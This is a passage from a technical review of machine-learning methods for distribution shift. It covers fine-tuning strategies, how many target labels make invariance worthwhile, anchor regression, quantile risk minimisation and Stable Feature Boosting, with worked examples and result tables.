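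In the example, starting $v$ at 2 avoids the distortion, because the model then makes no errors on the fine-tuning data and its weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the last layer first and then update all the weights. They prove that this avoids distortion when the pretrained features are perfect, and they also test it on real networks with imperfect features.

The researchers trained each network on labelled examples from one domain, then tested it in that domain and in others. A developer with target labels can treat the scores in the tuned domain as the accuracy gained and the scores in the other domains as the accuracy lost.

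| Tuned on | Tested on | All weights | Last layer only | Last layer, then all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (DomainNet) | Sketches | 84.5% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images of North America | North America | 56.5% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Same collection | 97.3% | 91.8% | 97.5% |
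| | A near-copy (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Average over all datasets | Tuned domain (6 tests) | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| | Other domains (10 tests) | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

On average, full fine-tuning gained about two points over last-layer training in the tuned domain and lost about seven elsewhere. Training the last layer before full fine-tuning had the best average in both. But for classifying satellite images only of North America, ordinary full fine-tuning beat training the last layer first by nearly five points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features were poor for this task, which would put a method that stays close to them at a disadvantage.

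Stopping full fine-tuning earlier did not solve the problem. When the researchers used labels from the other domains to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% on those domains and last-layer training averaged 67.1%. Measurements of the features fit the theory only loosely. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of images from the tuned domain by an average distance of 0.0188 and those from the other domain by 0.0167. The tuned domain's features moved more, as predicted, but the other domain's moved nearly as much, whereas in the linear model some directions do not move at all. Training the last layer first cut both distances to about a twentieth or less, which is stronger support for the proposed remedy.

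### Updating selected layers

The best layers to fine-tune depend on the kind of shift, and the last layer is not always the right choice. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes *surgical fine-tuning*, which updates one block of neighbouring layers and freezes the rest. The idea is that a shift usually changes only one step in the process that produces the data. If a new camera makes every image darker, updating the early layers can compensate, and the later ones can stay fixed. If the images stay the same but the labels change their meaning, only the last layer needs to be updated.

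Lee and colleagues trained networks on a large source dataset and then tuned them on a small labelled sample from the target domain. They tried tuning each block in turn and used held-out target data to pick the best block.

| Target dataset | What changed | All weights | Best single block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Blur, noise and other corruption | 79.9 | 82.8 | First |
| ImageNet-C | Blur, noise and other corruption | 50.7 | 51.6 | First |
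| Living-17 | Different kinds of the same animals | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle |
| Entity-30 | Different kinds of the same objects | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | Every label renumbered | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | Background no longer related to bird | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer |
| CelebA | Gender no longer related to hair colour | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

Tuning only the best block beat full fine-tuning on every dataset, though the difference on Living-17 is within the experimental error. The largest gain was on CIFAR-Flip, where label 0 became label 9, label 1 became label 8, and so on. The untuned network scored 0%, although its features were as useful as before. Of the seven tests, this is the closest to reversing the colour rule, but it changes the meaning of every feature, not just an unstable one. The Waterbirds and CelebA targets contain equal numbers from each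 group, so tuning on them teaches the network to ignore the background or the person's gender, as deep feature reweighting does.

Small samples are enough when the right block is tuned. For corrupted images, tuning the first block helped with as few as one labelled image per class. Its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of labels grew, and Lee and colleagues expect updating more of the network to work better when target data are plentiful.

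Tuning the wrong part of a network can leave its accuracy far lower than tuning the right part. In another experiment, the researchers damaged one part of a trained network with random noise, then tried to repair the network by tuning different parts. When the damage was in the first block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, tuning everything gave 87.8%, and tuning only the last layer gave 33.7%. When the damage was in the last layer, tuning that layer gave 91.8%, tuning everything gave 91.3%, and tuning only the first block gave 37.4%. Full fine-tuning was not the best option in either case, but it was much safer for a developer who did not know what had changed.

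Trying every block takes several training runs and some target labels to choose between them. Lee and colleagues also tested an automatic rule that gives a higher learning rate to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. The rule needs only one run and matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-Flip, however, it scored 87.7, improving on full fine-tuning by less than a quarter as much as the best block did.

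The results for hospitals came from Camelyon17, the tumour-recognition task in WILDS. Lee and colleagues used a pretrained network that scored 86.2% in the new domain before any tuning on it. Updating the last layer raised this to 90.1%, updating all the weights to 92.3%, and updating only the first layer to 95.6%. They attribute the success of tuning the first layer to differences in lighting between hospitals. If so, the labels mainly helped the network process the new images properly, and the result is only weak evidence about confounded information. Galstyan and colleagues also reached 92.3% at the test hospital with frozen pretrained features and no labels from it, so such scores don't always require target labels.

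A different fine-tuning method worked best on satellite images. Without tuning, the network scored 35.5% on new regions and periods. Updating the last three blocks raised this to 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning. Updating only the last layer gave 36.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the developer could not have relied on it to improve accuracy.

### Accuracy lost in the next domain

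Feature distortion harms a model even where the correct rule stays the same. With confounded information, the risk is that the rule learned from the target labels is right in that domain but wrong in the next. Keeping the features fixed does not remove this risk. In Coloured MNIST, the last layer fitted to the test domain on unchanged features is wrong 90% of the time in a domain where colour agrees with 90% of the labels.

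Toyota and Fukumizu (2022) measured this loss in *Invariance Learning based on Label Hierarchy*. They wanted to learn an invariant predictor when detailed labels exist in only one domain. Their method applies IRMv1's penalty to cheaper, coarser labels from several domains, while it learns the detailed task from the single domain. For comparison, they pretrained a network on the coarse task and fine-tuned it on the detailed one.

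One of their datasets is a version of Coloured MNIST with three classes of digit. The researchers trained each network on the detailed task with 5,000 images from a domain where colour was informative, then tested it in that domain and in one where the colour rule was reversed. They varied the share of labels that were randomly wrong, which determines how reliably a digit's shape predicts its label.

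| Wrong labels | Greyscale network, both domains | Fine-tuned, tuned domain | Fine-tuned, reversed domain | Invariant, tuned domain | Invariant, reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.0% | 85.5% | 49.7% | 84.8% | 79.2% |
| 15% | 82.8% | 82.3% | 32.3% | 79.7% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 78.0% | 80.0% | 20.1% | 74.5% | 70.7% |
| 25% | 72.9% | 77.1% | 12.8% | 71.4% | 64.4% |

The fine-tuned network was always the more accurate of the two in its own domain, by 0.7 to 5.7 points, and much less accurate in the reversed one. Using colour improved its accuracy in its own domain only when shape was fairly unreliable. It beat a network that never saw colour by about four points when 25% of the labels were wrong, but was less accurate than that network when 10% were wrong, so in that case it lost robustness without gaining accuracy.

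Training only the last layer gave almost the same result. With 20% of the labels wrong, the model scored 79.6% in the tuned domain and 20.0% in the reversed one. Freezing the features prevented the network from distorting them, but the new last layer still learned the colour rule from the tuned domain's labels.

The researchers found a similar contrast with photographs of land birds, water birds and scenes without birds. The fine-tuned network scored 90.9% on the backgrounds it was tuned on and 36.4% when they were swapped. The invariant method scored 89.7% and 72.7%, about one point lower than fine-tuning in the tuned domain and 36 points higher in the other. Last-layer training scored lowest in both, at 76.7% and 5.2%.

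These comparisons give the invariant method an advantage, partly because the coarse labels came from several domains, including the reversed one, and so provided some information about how colour or background behaves there. The fine-tuned network had been pretrained on the same labels, but fine-tuning on a single domain did nothing to preserve what it had learned from them. The tests also reverse the unstable feature by design, whereas most changes of hospital or camera will be milder.

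Another experiment varied the size of the change. The inputs had one stable and one unstable coordinate, and a number $e$ set how the unstable coordinate related to the label. The researchers tuned each model at one value of $e$ and tested it at $-e$.

| Size of $e$ | Fine-tuned | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 79.9% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 78.3% |
| 10 | 57.5% | 88.4% |
| 30 | 40.2% | 86.5% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 69.9% |

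Fine-tuning had the higher average score when the two domains were the same or nearly so, but it failed completely when they were far apart. The invariant method's scores varied by more than 20 points between runs at several values of $e$, so the small differences in the table are unreliable, but the fine-tuned model's failure is not in doubt.

A domain can also change while the model is in use. If Mount Sinai swapped the scanners in its wards with those in its emergency department, a model tuned before the swap would associate each scanner's mark with the wrong department, even though the patients and the building were the same.

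If the features of such a model still work, the hospital needs only a new last layer, and a company that serves many hospitals can keep one network with a separate last layer for each. But the hospital cannot detect the change from labels collected before it happened, so it would have to keep labelling some of its new X-rays to find out when the old layer had stopped working.

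## How many target labels tip the balance

A hospital with ten labelled X-rays of its own will usually do better with a model trained elsewhere, while a hospital with 100,000 may not need one. Between these extremes, the choice depends on the number of labels, the number of features in the model and the size of the shift.

The simplest way to use target labels is to ignore the source data (the data from the training domains) and train on the labels alone. For a linear regression with $d$ features and $n$ target labels, the excess risk of this *target-only* model shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/n$, while the excess risk of a fixed source model does not depend on $n$. The source model therefore tends to do better when labels are scarce, but the target-only model does better with enough labels, unless the source model already has no excess risk on the target. *Negative transfer* occurs when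 using source data gives worse results than training on the target labels alone.

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask when knowing which features are stable helps a developer who has some target labels. Their theory covers linear regression with squared error, where they can calculate the answer.

### An example with a growing shift

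Their example is a simplified diagnosis of skin cancer. Two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are causes of the label $Y$, and two others, $X_3$ and $X_4$, are symptoms:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4$$

The two causes and the three noise terms $U$ are independent, each with variance 1. In the target domain, the equations for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each gain a term $t$, while those for $Y$ and $X_4$ stay the same. The symptom $X_3$ is now too high by $t$ as an estimate of the label.

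The best predictor in the source domain is $(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)/3$. In the target domain, its predictions are too high by $t/3$ on average, so its squared error is $1/3 + t^2/9$. Leaving out $X_3$ gives the best invariant model, $(X_1+X_2+X_4)/2$, which has an error of $1/2$ for any $t$. Using the causes alone gives an error of 1.

The full source model is better than the best invariant model until $t$ reaches $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.22, and better than a model that uses only the causes until $t$ reaches about 2.45. The causes-only model is never the best choice here, because it leaves out a symptom whose relation to the label is stable.

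The last column of the table gives the number of target labels a target-only regression on all four features needs to have a lower expected error than any of the three source models. These numbers are for normally distributed noise, where the regression's expected error with $n > 6$ labels is $(n+1)(n-2)/\big(3n(n-6)\big)$.

| Shift $t$ | Full source model | Best invariant model | Causes alone | Labels for target-only to win |
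|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 66 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 21 |
| 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 16 |

Invariance therefore helps most when the shift is large and the developer has fewer than 16 target labels. When the shift is small, the full source model is the better choice, and beating it takes many more labels.

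IRM would not find the best invariant model in this example. Kostin and colleagues suppose two training domains that differ only in the average of $X_1$. The regression on all four features has the same coefficients and the same error of $1/3$ in both. It therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and since it has the lowest training error, IRM selects it. V-REx selects it too, because the errors are equal. The relation between $X_3$ and the label changes only in the target domain, so no penalty computed on the training domains can detect the problem.

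Invariant causal prediction does even worse. It returns only $X_1$, the one feature that all the passing sets share. A regression on $X_1$ has a target error of $2+t^2$ because it does not account for the shift in $X_2$. To find the best invariant model, a developer must know in advance which symptom will shift or use target labels to find out.

### Choosing among source models

Kostin and colleagues start with a list of feature sets that might be invariant and fit a source model to each. The *risk margin* of a candidate, $\Delta$, is its target risk minus that of the best candidate on the list. In the example with $t=3$, the best invariant model beats the full source model by a margin of 0.83. With $t=1$, the full source model is better by only 0.06, so bad candidates are easier to recognise when the shift is large.

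Their procedure splits the target labels into two halves and works in two steps:

1. Train a target-only model on the first half. Keep the source models whose predictions on the target inputs are close to it, with an average squared difference of at most a constant times $d/n$. If none are close enough, use the target-only model.
2. On the second half, combine the remaining models into a weighted average that favours those with low error. Discard any model whose predictions are too far from this average, then repeat with those that remain. Stop when no more models drop out and use the average. If every model would drop out, use the one closest to the average.

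The first step guards against negative transfer. A source model that is far from the target-only model is probably wrong about the target domain, because the target-only model is within about $d/n$ of the best model. The second step can use a stricter limit, which depends on the logarithm of the number of remaining candidates instead of the number of features.

A simpler approach is to pick the candidate with the lowest error on the $n$ target labels. Its standard guarantee is much weaker, because it may need a margin of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ to identify the better candidate, whereas the two-step procedure needs about $1/n$. With 100 labels, these margins are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The simpler approach can also cause negative transfer if every candidate is bad.

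### What the procedure guarantees

Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the target excess risk of the best candidate and $\alpha$ the accepted probability of failure. With unlimited source data, the excess risk of the procedure's final model is, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, no more than

$$\min\left\{\, C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\alpha)}{n},\ \ \varepsilon^* + \Delta_{\max} \right\}$$

The first term is the guarantee for the target-only model, up to the constant $C$. The second is the excess risk of the best candidate plus $\Delta_{\max}$, the largest margin that is too small for the procedure to detect. A margin counts as too small if it is below a constant times

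$$\varepsilon^* + \frac{\log M + \log(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

where $M$ is the number of candidates that survive the first step. If all the other candidates have larger margins, $\Delta_{\max}$ is zero and the procedure does as well as the best candidate. With limited source data, the second term also includes an error that shrinks as the source data grow.

The threshold includes $\varepsilon^*$, so if the best candidate is poor, the procedure may select one that is several times worse. More labels do not remove this part of the threshold, but they improve the target-only guarantee.

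The theorem also requires a minimum number of target labels, which grows roughly as $d\log(d/\alpha)$ and doesn't depend on how accurate the final model has to be. With ten features and a 5% chance of failure, the minimum is 53 times an unspecified constant. A target-only regression needs about $d/\varepsilon$ labels to reach an excess risk of $\varepsilon$, which for ten features and $\varepsilon=0.001$ is 10,000, again times a constant. The number of labels saved can therefore be very large if the list contains a nearly perfect candidate and the others are clearly worse.

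### Why fewer labels are not enough

Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid needing about $1/\Delta$ labels. They construct two possible target domains and two source models. Each model is better than the other by $\Delta$ in one of the domains, and the source data don't show which domain is the real one. The labels have noise with a variance of 1.

With at most $1/(16\Delta)$ target labels, any rule for choosing between the models picks the worse one at least 7/16 of the time (44%) in at least one of the two domains. For a margin of 0.01, this applies to six labels or fewer. In the same construction, the choice becomes reliable slowly as labels are added. If the two domains are equally likely, even the best rule is wrong 31% of the time with 100 labels and 16% with 400.

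A second theorem covers every learning algorithm, including those that average the candidate models or train a new one. If an algorithm has fewer than a constant divided by $\Delta$ labels, there is some target domain in which its excess risk is at least $\Delta/8$ with a fixed probability.

These are worst-case results, and the harm from a wrong choice is limited. When there are too few labels to tell two candidates apart, their risks differ by at most about $1/n$. A target-only model could have an excess risk of about $d/n$, so with many features even the worse candidate may outperform it. The lower bound matters most to a developer who has a nearly perfect candidate on the list and wants its full accuracy.

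### How much causal knowledge helps

Causal knowledge shortens the list of candidates. In the skin-cancer example, a developer who knows which variables shift needs only two candidates, the best invariant model and the full source model. A developer who has only the training domains is left with eight feature sets, those that contain $X_1$, and one with no knowledge has 16.

Kostin and colleagues simulated all three lists with 1,000 source examples and either four or eight target labels. Whichever list it used, the procedure did about as well as the full source model for small shifts, and its error approached that of the best invariant model for large shifts. For medium shifts, four labels were too few to discard the bad candidates reliably, so the error rose above that of the best invariant model, generally by more with longer lists. With eight labels, the error was closer to that of the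 best invariant model for all three lists.

In linear models where the shift adds something to the features, the risk of every non-invariant candidate typically grows with $t^2$, while the risk of the invariant ones stays the same. A few labels are then enough to reject the non-invariant candidates, but they may not be enough to find the best invariant one. In the example, the model that uses only the causes and the best invariant model differ in risk by $1/2$, and a larger shift does not increase this difference.

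Even a developer who knows the full causal diagram may not be able to shorten the list much if it must include the best feature set for every possible target. Kostin and colleagues construct a case where all but one of the features cause the label and only the remaining feature can shift. More than half of all possible feature sets must stay on the list, because each could be the best for some target domain.

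Starting from a list of every feature set also saves few labels if the first step keeps most of them. There are $2^d$ sets, and the logarithm of $2^d$ is about $0.69d$, so the number of target labels needed to choose between them is of the same order as the number needed to train on target labels alone. The procedure saves many more labels when the first step rejects nearly all the sets.

### Experiments on a light tunnel and on genes

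Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a controllable lamp, polarising filters and light sensors. They predicted one sensor's reading from other measurements. The three training domains had 10,000 measurements each, and the researchers changed another setting to produce a strong shift in the target domain. Their candidates were the feature sets that passed the test used in invariant causal prediction.

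Over 50 runs, the source model had the highest target error. Anchor regression, which penalises a model for predicting too high on average in some domains and too low in others, had the next highest. Invariant causal prediction did somewhat better than both. The two-step procedure had low error with few target labels. With more labels, it beat simply picking the candidate with the lowest error.

A second light-tunnel experiment used photographs and included IRM. The task was to predict the lamp's brightness from the 512 features that CLIP, a pretrained image model, computes for each picture. The researchers trained linear models with ERM, IRM and a method that minimises the highest error among the training domains. They applied each method to every combination of the three training domains, which gave 21 candidates.

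When trained on all three domains, the three methods produced very similar models with high target error. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the training domains and to the large number of features. However, they set IRM's penalty weight to only 1, so a weak penalty could also explain why IRM resembled ERM. Among the methods with access to target labels, only the two-step procedure moved from the best candidate's accuracy towards the target-only model's as labels increased. Picking the candidate with the lowest error led to negative transfer, even though the target-only model was among the candidates. The results are averages over only five runs.

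The task in the third experiment was to predict the activity of one gene in human cells from that of nine others. The training domains were untreated cells and three groups of cells, each with a different gene suppressed. The target was the group with the largest shift, and the number of target labels ranged from 5 to 60. Invariant causal prediction accepted no feature set, probably because many unmeasured genes act as confounders, so the researchers used all 512 feature sets as candidates. Since causal knowledge had not narrowed the candidates, any gain would come from using target labels to choose among source models.

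The experiments also test a slightly different procedure from the one in the theorem. They set the two cut-offs from an estimate of the noise in the target data because this worked best in practice, but these values may not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Correcting a source model

A developer can also use target labels to correct a source model. In the skin-cancer example, the full source model is wrong only because its predictions are too high by $t/3$. Subtracting its average error on $n$ target labels brings the expected squared error down to

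$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3n}$$

for any size of shift. With three labels this is 0.44, already better than the 0.50 of the best invariant model. A target-only regression needs 16 labels to do better than 0.50 because it has to learn four weights and an intercept, while the correction has to learn only one number. The developer must know that the shift affects only the average, though. If it changed the weights as well, subtracting a constant would not be enough.

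Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, develop a general theory of such corrections. They assume that the developer has plenty of source data, many unlabelled target examples and a few target labels, and that the label causes the features, as when a disease produces the marks on an X-ray.

For target-only training, they prove that no method can guarantee an excess risk below a constant times

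$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)\cdot\min\left\{\frac{d}{n},\,1\right\}$$

With 1,000 features and $n=100$ target labels, target-only training cannot guarantee an error much below the variance of the label. But if the shift involves only $r$ dimensions, most of the model can be learned from the source data, and the part of the excess risk due to scarce target labels falls to about $r/n$, ignoring constants and the variance of the label. With $r=5$, that is 0.05.

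Ha and Chen study three kinds of shift. In the first, a new hidden confounder affects both the features and the label in the target domain. In the second, a few of the relations between features change. In the third, the label's effect on some of the features changes. Each shift requires a different starting model and kind of correction.

One of their examples has three features whose averages shift between domains. The starting model's average prediction must be the same in both domains, which gives the weights $(47, 59, 71)/272$. The best weights for the target are $(68, 68, 68)/272$. Fine-tuning recovers the information that invariance left out by changing the weights by $(21, 9, -3)/272$. The developer can calculate the direction of this change from the source data and the unlabelled target data, and needs target labels only to determine how far to move in that direction.

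Unlabelled target data help in this example because the label causes the features, so a change in how the label produces them can also change their distribution. If the features caused the label, unlabelled examples would show how common each input is but not how the label depends on it. Even when the label causes the features, unlabelled target data do not improve the worst-case guarantee without source data.

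A developer who does not know what kind of shift has occurred can fine-tune several starting models and use a small set of held-out target labels to choose among the results. The number of labels needed for this choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of starting models, much as in the procedure by Kostin and colleagues. That procedure chooses among fixed candidates, whose excess risk remains as more labels arrive, whereas fine-tuned models can keep improving. Fine-tuning depends on stronger assumptions, however, since at least one starting model must suit the actual shift.

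### How many patients outside data are worth

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of source data using the combined records of about 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. The four tasks were to predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, kidney injury within 48 hours, and blood levels of lactate and creatinine.

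The researchers used each database in turn as the target and drew increasingly large random samples of its patients, starting with 25. They compared a model trained only on the other databases, the same model adjusted to the sampled patients, and a new model trained on the sampled patients alone. Most of the results are for models made of many small decision trees. To adjust these, the researchers changed the predicted values at the ends of the branches but kept the questions that divide the patients, which left less to learn from a small sample.

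With very few target patients, using the outside model unchanged worked best. With more, adjusting it worked best, and with a large number, the outside data no longer helped.

Londschien and colleagues measure the value of the outside data by the number of target patients needed to train an equally good model from scratch. For five of the databases, from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, that number was about 1,500 to 15,000. The outside data stopped being useful once around 10,000 to 50,000 target patients were available. In these cases, a hospital with a few hundred patients would therefore gain a great deal from outside data, while a large hospital network might gain nothing.

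The outside data were much less useful to a children's hospital in China, where for lactate and creatinine they helped only about as much as data from 100 of its own patients. The other databases contain mostly adults, and the children's creatinine levels were much lower on average. A developer cannot judge the value of source data from their size alone, because the same data can be equivalent to data from 100 patients at one hospital and 15,000 at another.

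The upper figures are less certain than the lower ones because the researchers extrapolated the curves when a database had too few patients to show where the outside data stopped helping. The Amsterdam database, for example, had only 8,946 patients with the measurements needed for creatinine.

The study also gives an idea of how much invariance helps when there are no target labels. The outside models used anchor regression, or a version of it for decision trees, with a penalty whose strength is set by $\gamma$. For creatinine, decision trees with a well-chosen penalty had about 1% less squared error than those without one on four of the target databases, and about 3% less on the children's hospital. Even a 1% gain can be useful. On one of the American databases, it took about twice as many target patients to match the model with the penalty as to match the one without it. At the children's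 hospital, fewer than 100 patients were enough to match even the model with the penalty.

These gains depend on choosing $\gamma$ well, which is difficult without target data. Londschien and colleagues held out one training database at a time and chose the value that worked best on average. This usually gave a value between 1 (no penalty) and 4, which was reasonable for targets similar to the training databases but too low for the most different ones. When they adjusted the models to target patients, they could also use those patients' labels to choose $\gamma$, and therefore how much invariance to keep.

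## Methods that combine stable and unstable information

Several methods aim to combine some benefits of IRM and target fine-tuning. Anchor regression and quantile risk minimisation keep part of the unstable information and protect only against limited shifts. Other methods separate stable from unstable features, then learn how to use the unstable ones from target-domain data, sometimes without labels. Each method relies on an assumption about how domains differ and can perform poorly when that assumption is wrong.

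### Protection against shifts of a limited size

Exact invariance protects against arbitrarily large shifts, but real shifts are seldom that large. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, therefore propose a method with an adjustable amount of protection. It needs an *anchor*, a recorded variable such as the hospital or the year. The anchor may influence the inputs, the label and any hidden confounders, but none of them may influence it. For a linear predictor with weights $b$, and with all variables centred on zero, the objective is

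$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big]$$

Here $Y-X^\top b$ is the prediction error, and $P_A$ extracts the part of it that a linear function of the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the domain, that part is the average error in each domain. The first term then measures how much the errors vary within domains, and the second measures how far each domain's average error is from zero.

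Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares, which is ERM. At $\gamma=0$, the method ignores differences between domain averages. As $\gamma$ grows, the method pushes the average error towards zero in every domain. If the anchor affects the label only through the inputs and is unrelated to the confounders, a very large $\gamma$ can recover the causal rule. If either condition fails, the learned rule may not be causal, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the method limits the worst-case error for shifts up to a certain strength.

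The skin-cancer example by Kostin and colleagues shows what $\gamma$ does. In this example, a shift adds $t$ to both causes of the label and to $X_3$, one of the label's two symptoms. Suppose two training domains of equal size have $t=1$ and $t=-1$. The table gives the squared error in the target domain.

| $\gamma$ | No shift | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.778 | 1.333 | 11.444 |
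| 1 (ERM) | 0.355 | 0.364 | 0.388 | 0.430 | 1.182 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.376 | 0.450 |
| Very large | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The method gives the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large as those in training, so $\gamma = 4$ is best for shifts up to twice as large. Even the most cautious setting has an error of 0.375, compared with 0.50 for the best model that leaves out $X_3$. This setting keeps all four features but chooses their weights so that the effects of the shift cancel.

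This works only if the target domain shifts in the same direction as the training domains. If $X_3$ alone shifted by 3, the error at a very large $\gamma$ would be 0.94, and leaving out $X_3$ would give a lower error. The penalty also detects only changes in averages. In the three-variable example by Arjovsky and colleagues, every variable averages zero in every domain, so the penalty is always zero and anchor regression gives the same result as ERM. In the intensive-care study by Londschien and colleagues, the gains from a well-chosen $\gamma$ were mostly small.

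### A chosen probability of success

Quantile risk minimisation limits protection by probability, not by the size of the shift. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, proposed the method, which treats domains as random draws from a distribution $Q$. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines it, a predictor generalises with risk $t$ at level $\alpha$ if its risk is at most $t$ with a probability of at least $\alpha$ in a randomly drawn domain. The method looks for the predictor with the lowest such $t$:

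$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{e\sim Q}\big(R^e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha$$

In the two-clue example, the unstable clue is 85% reliable in 95% of hospitals and 35% reliable in the rest, while the stable clue is 77.5% reliable everywhere. With $\alpha=0.9$, the method selects the unstable clue, because its error is only 15% in more than 90% of hospitals. With $\alpha=0.99$, the hospitals where the unstable clue is 35% reliable also count, which raises that clue's $t$ to 65%. The method then selects the stable clue, whose error is 22.5%. The choice changes at $\alpha=0.95$.

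The developer can therefore say directly how much risk is acceptable. But the training domains must be a fair sample of the domains where people will use the model, and there must be enough of them to show how often bad ones occur. In this example, a random sample of 20 hospitals has a 36% chance of including no bad ones.

Coloured MNIST has only two training domains. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* used values of $\alpha$ within $10^{-43}$ of 1 for this dataset. Two domains are too few to estimate such a probability, so $\alpha$ was in effect another penalty weight. The method's test accuracy was 71.4%, close to 71.6% for V-REx and 69.7% for IRM.

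### Relearning only the unstable part

With target labels, a developer can keep the stable part of a model fixed and refit only the unstable part. Jiang and Veitch (2022) do this in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*. As *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes their method, it adds the log-odds of the stable prediction $p_S$ and the unstable prediction $p_U$:

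$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \operatorname{logit}(p_S) + \operatorname{logit}(p_U)$$

The method assumes that the label causes both the stable and the unstable features, and that the domain does not affect the stable ones. It relies on this assumption to find the stable features, so it can choose the wrong ones if the assumption is false. On synthetic data in which the stable feature instead caused the label, it scored 43.5% in the test domain, compared with 69.6% for IRM.

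### Stable predictions as noisy labels

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* introduces Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), which adapts the unstable part without any target labels. It works in five steps:

1. Train a stable predictor on the training domains, with IRM or a similar method, and calibrate it. Learn a separate set of unstable features at the same time.
2. Apply the stable predictor to unlabelled target examples and use its predictions as noisy labels, called pseudo-labels.
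3. Train a classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct this classifier for the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.
5. Combine its predictions with the stable ones.

The third step leaves out the stable features because they already explain the pseudo-labels completely. If a model used both kinds of feature, nothing in training would push it to learn from the unstable ones.

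For the fourth step, let $\hat{Y}$ be the pseudo-label, $X_U$ the unstable features, and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ the probabilities that the pseudo-label is correct when the true label is 0 or 1. The corrected prediction is

$$P(Y=1\mid X_U)=\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1\mid X_U)+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}$$

In the Coloured MNIST test domain, a calibrated stable predictor gives label 1 a probability of 0.75 or 0.25, depending on the digit's shape. Pseudo-labels drawn with these probabilities are correct $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ of the time. The developer can calculate this accuracy from the stable predictor's probabilities, without any labels.

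Take the images whose colour suggested label 1 in training. Only 10% of them have that label in the test domain, but 40% receive it as a pseudo-label, because the mistakes in the pseudo-labels pull the figure towards 50%. The correction recovers the right answer:

$$\frac{0.40+0.625-1}{0.625+0.625-1}=0.10$$

The fifth step adds the log-odds of the two predictions and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, which the sum would otherwise count twice. If 1% of patients are ill and neither kind of feature is informative, both predictions are 1%. Without the subtraction, the combined prediction would be about 0.01% instead of 1%.

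Without the bias correction, colour would not improve accuracy here. A probability of 40% corresponds to log-odds of −0.41, too small to outweigh the 1.10 from shape, so the combined prediction would still follow shape and be right 75% of the time. After correction, colour contributes −2.20 and accuracy rises to 90%.

In the Coloured MNIST experiments, accuracy was 70.6% before adaptation, 78.0% after uncorrected adaptation and 83.4% after corrected adaptation. Calibrating the stable predictor as well raised it to 84.9%. Repeating the procedure five times, with the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels each time, gave 88.7%, almost the same as the 89.0% from adapting with true labels. The standard errors for the results without repetition were around two to three points, so the gains from individual steps are less certain than the overall gain.

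Calibration is important in theory too. If the stable predictor's confidence were 90% but it was right only 75% of the time, the calculation would give 25% for the images above, not 10%. Shape would again outweigh colour, and the gain in accuracy would disappear. A stable predictor that is calibrated but only slightly better than guessing is less of a problem, because SFB still approaches the best combined predictor as the amount of unlabelled data grows, although it needs more data to do so.

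### When the features are not independent

The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label in the target domain. For example, among images with the same label, knowing the shape must not help predict the colour.

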